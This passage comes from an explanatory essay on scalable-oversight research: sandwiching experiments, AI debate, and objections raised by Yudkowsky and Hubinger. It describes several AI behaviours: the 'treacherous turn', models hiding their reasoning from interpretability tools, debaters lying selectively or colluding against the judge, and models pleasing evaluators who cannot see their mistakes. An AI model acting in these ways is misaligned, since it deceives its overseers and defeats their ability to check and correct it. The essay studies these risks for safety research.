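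The remaining option is to make the supervisor weaker. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested taking people who could do a task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts. The same people can then grade the result without those limits. The QuALITY experiments already work roughly this way, since the "expert" is somebody who has read the whole story. Researchers can tighten the limits as models improve, or use an older model as the judge. The disadvantage is that a hurried reader differs from someone who can't understand the subject however long they study it. The 2021 proposal on sandwiching projects similarly noted that artificial limits weaken the comparison with superhuman AI.

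Cotra hoped that researchers could do most of the work before models overtook the best experts. If the same tools helped less capable people match more capable ones in many subjects and at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for the tools to stop working just above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commenting on a draft of her essay, thought this needed much more caution. A method might have worked only because the system couldn't yet model human psychology in detail, because little optimisation had gone into exploiting the method, or because the test resembled the training. All of this could change as systems become more capable. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in their experiments instead of assuming that success would continue.

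### Models that deceive strategically

The most serious of these changes would be for a model to recognize when researchers are testing it. Cotra discussed the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training because it understands that it is being trained, then causes harm once it is free to do so. Researchers might learn little about models that can plan this far ahead from experiments on models that can't.

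Yudkowsky saw some value in sandwiching as a test of deception. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, while it is still too weak to fool more careful people, who then check whether the method worked. But he added that the system must not anticipate this check, because it could then behave well just until the experiment ended. He put more hope in tools for learning what a model is thinking, though he expected a sufficiently capable system to hide its thoughts from those tools too.

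Cotra accepted that her proposed projects were not designed to uncover treachery. She replied that most other research didn't address it directly either, and she was unsure whether the theoretical work that did would succeed. She expected small-scale treachery to appear before the full-blown kind, and thought that people with experience of training real models would be better placed to find and study it. She also thought a significant share of the danger came from more ordinary failures, such as models learning to please evaluators who can't see their mistakes.

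Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, thought that if researchers had to fight a model's attempts to trick their tools, they had already lost. He preferred to use the tools during training to avoid producing such a model. Cotra worried that training a model to look good to the tools would make the tools unreliable. Hubinger considered this risk manageable as long as the model wasn't working against the tools.

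Debate does seem to let researchers study some deception. Bowman and colleagues thought it suited sandwiching because even a normally honest model has a reason to mislead when it must defend a wrong answer. But a debater assigned a wrong answer defends it in every session, so researchers can count how often it succeeds. A strategic deceiver might argue honestly in every test and lie only when it expected to get away with it, in which case high judge accuracy would not be reassuring. Two such debaters might also cooperate against the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their study.

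The models Engels and colleagues used also deceived only because a prompt told them to. The researchers thought that training models to behave adversarially over time would be more realistic, but they couldn't retrain many of the models because those were proprietary. Access to a model's weights would have been more useful for that experiment than a more capable model.

### Capable models and the most advanced models

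The case for needing capable models is strongest for sandwiching and for training with debate. Researchers needed language models to see how non-experts rely on an assistant that is usually right, and to discover that a critic needs a word limit. Anthropic also argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. If so, researchers can't study defences against strategic deception in models too weak to attempt it.

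The experiments are a weaker argument for working on the most advanced models, since several did not use them. Arnesen's Llama 3 debater, Wells's Qwen models and the Gemini Flash models that Kenton and colleagues trained were all well below the best of their time. Small models also catch up quickly. In the ratings that Engels and colleagues used, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 of 2024 scored 1152, slightly above Google's Gemini Pro of 2023 at 1131. For many of these experiments, a team without access to the newest systems could have waited a year or so and used a cheap model. But it would always have been studying the previous year's problems, which Anthropic wanted to avoid.

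Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on large models could itself speed up the release of dangerous ones. In 2021, Cotra similarly conceded that impressive demonstrations might attract investment in larger models, which slightly reduced her enthusiasm for her own proposal. Experiments with human debaters carry no such risk. They are slow and can't show what a trained model would do, but they can find weaknesses in the rules and the judges before anyone trains a model on the judges' verdicts. Few teams ran them for this purpose between 2018 and 2022, the best time to do so, when models were still too weak to debate.
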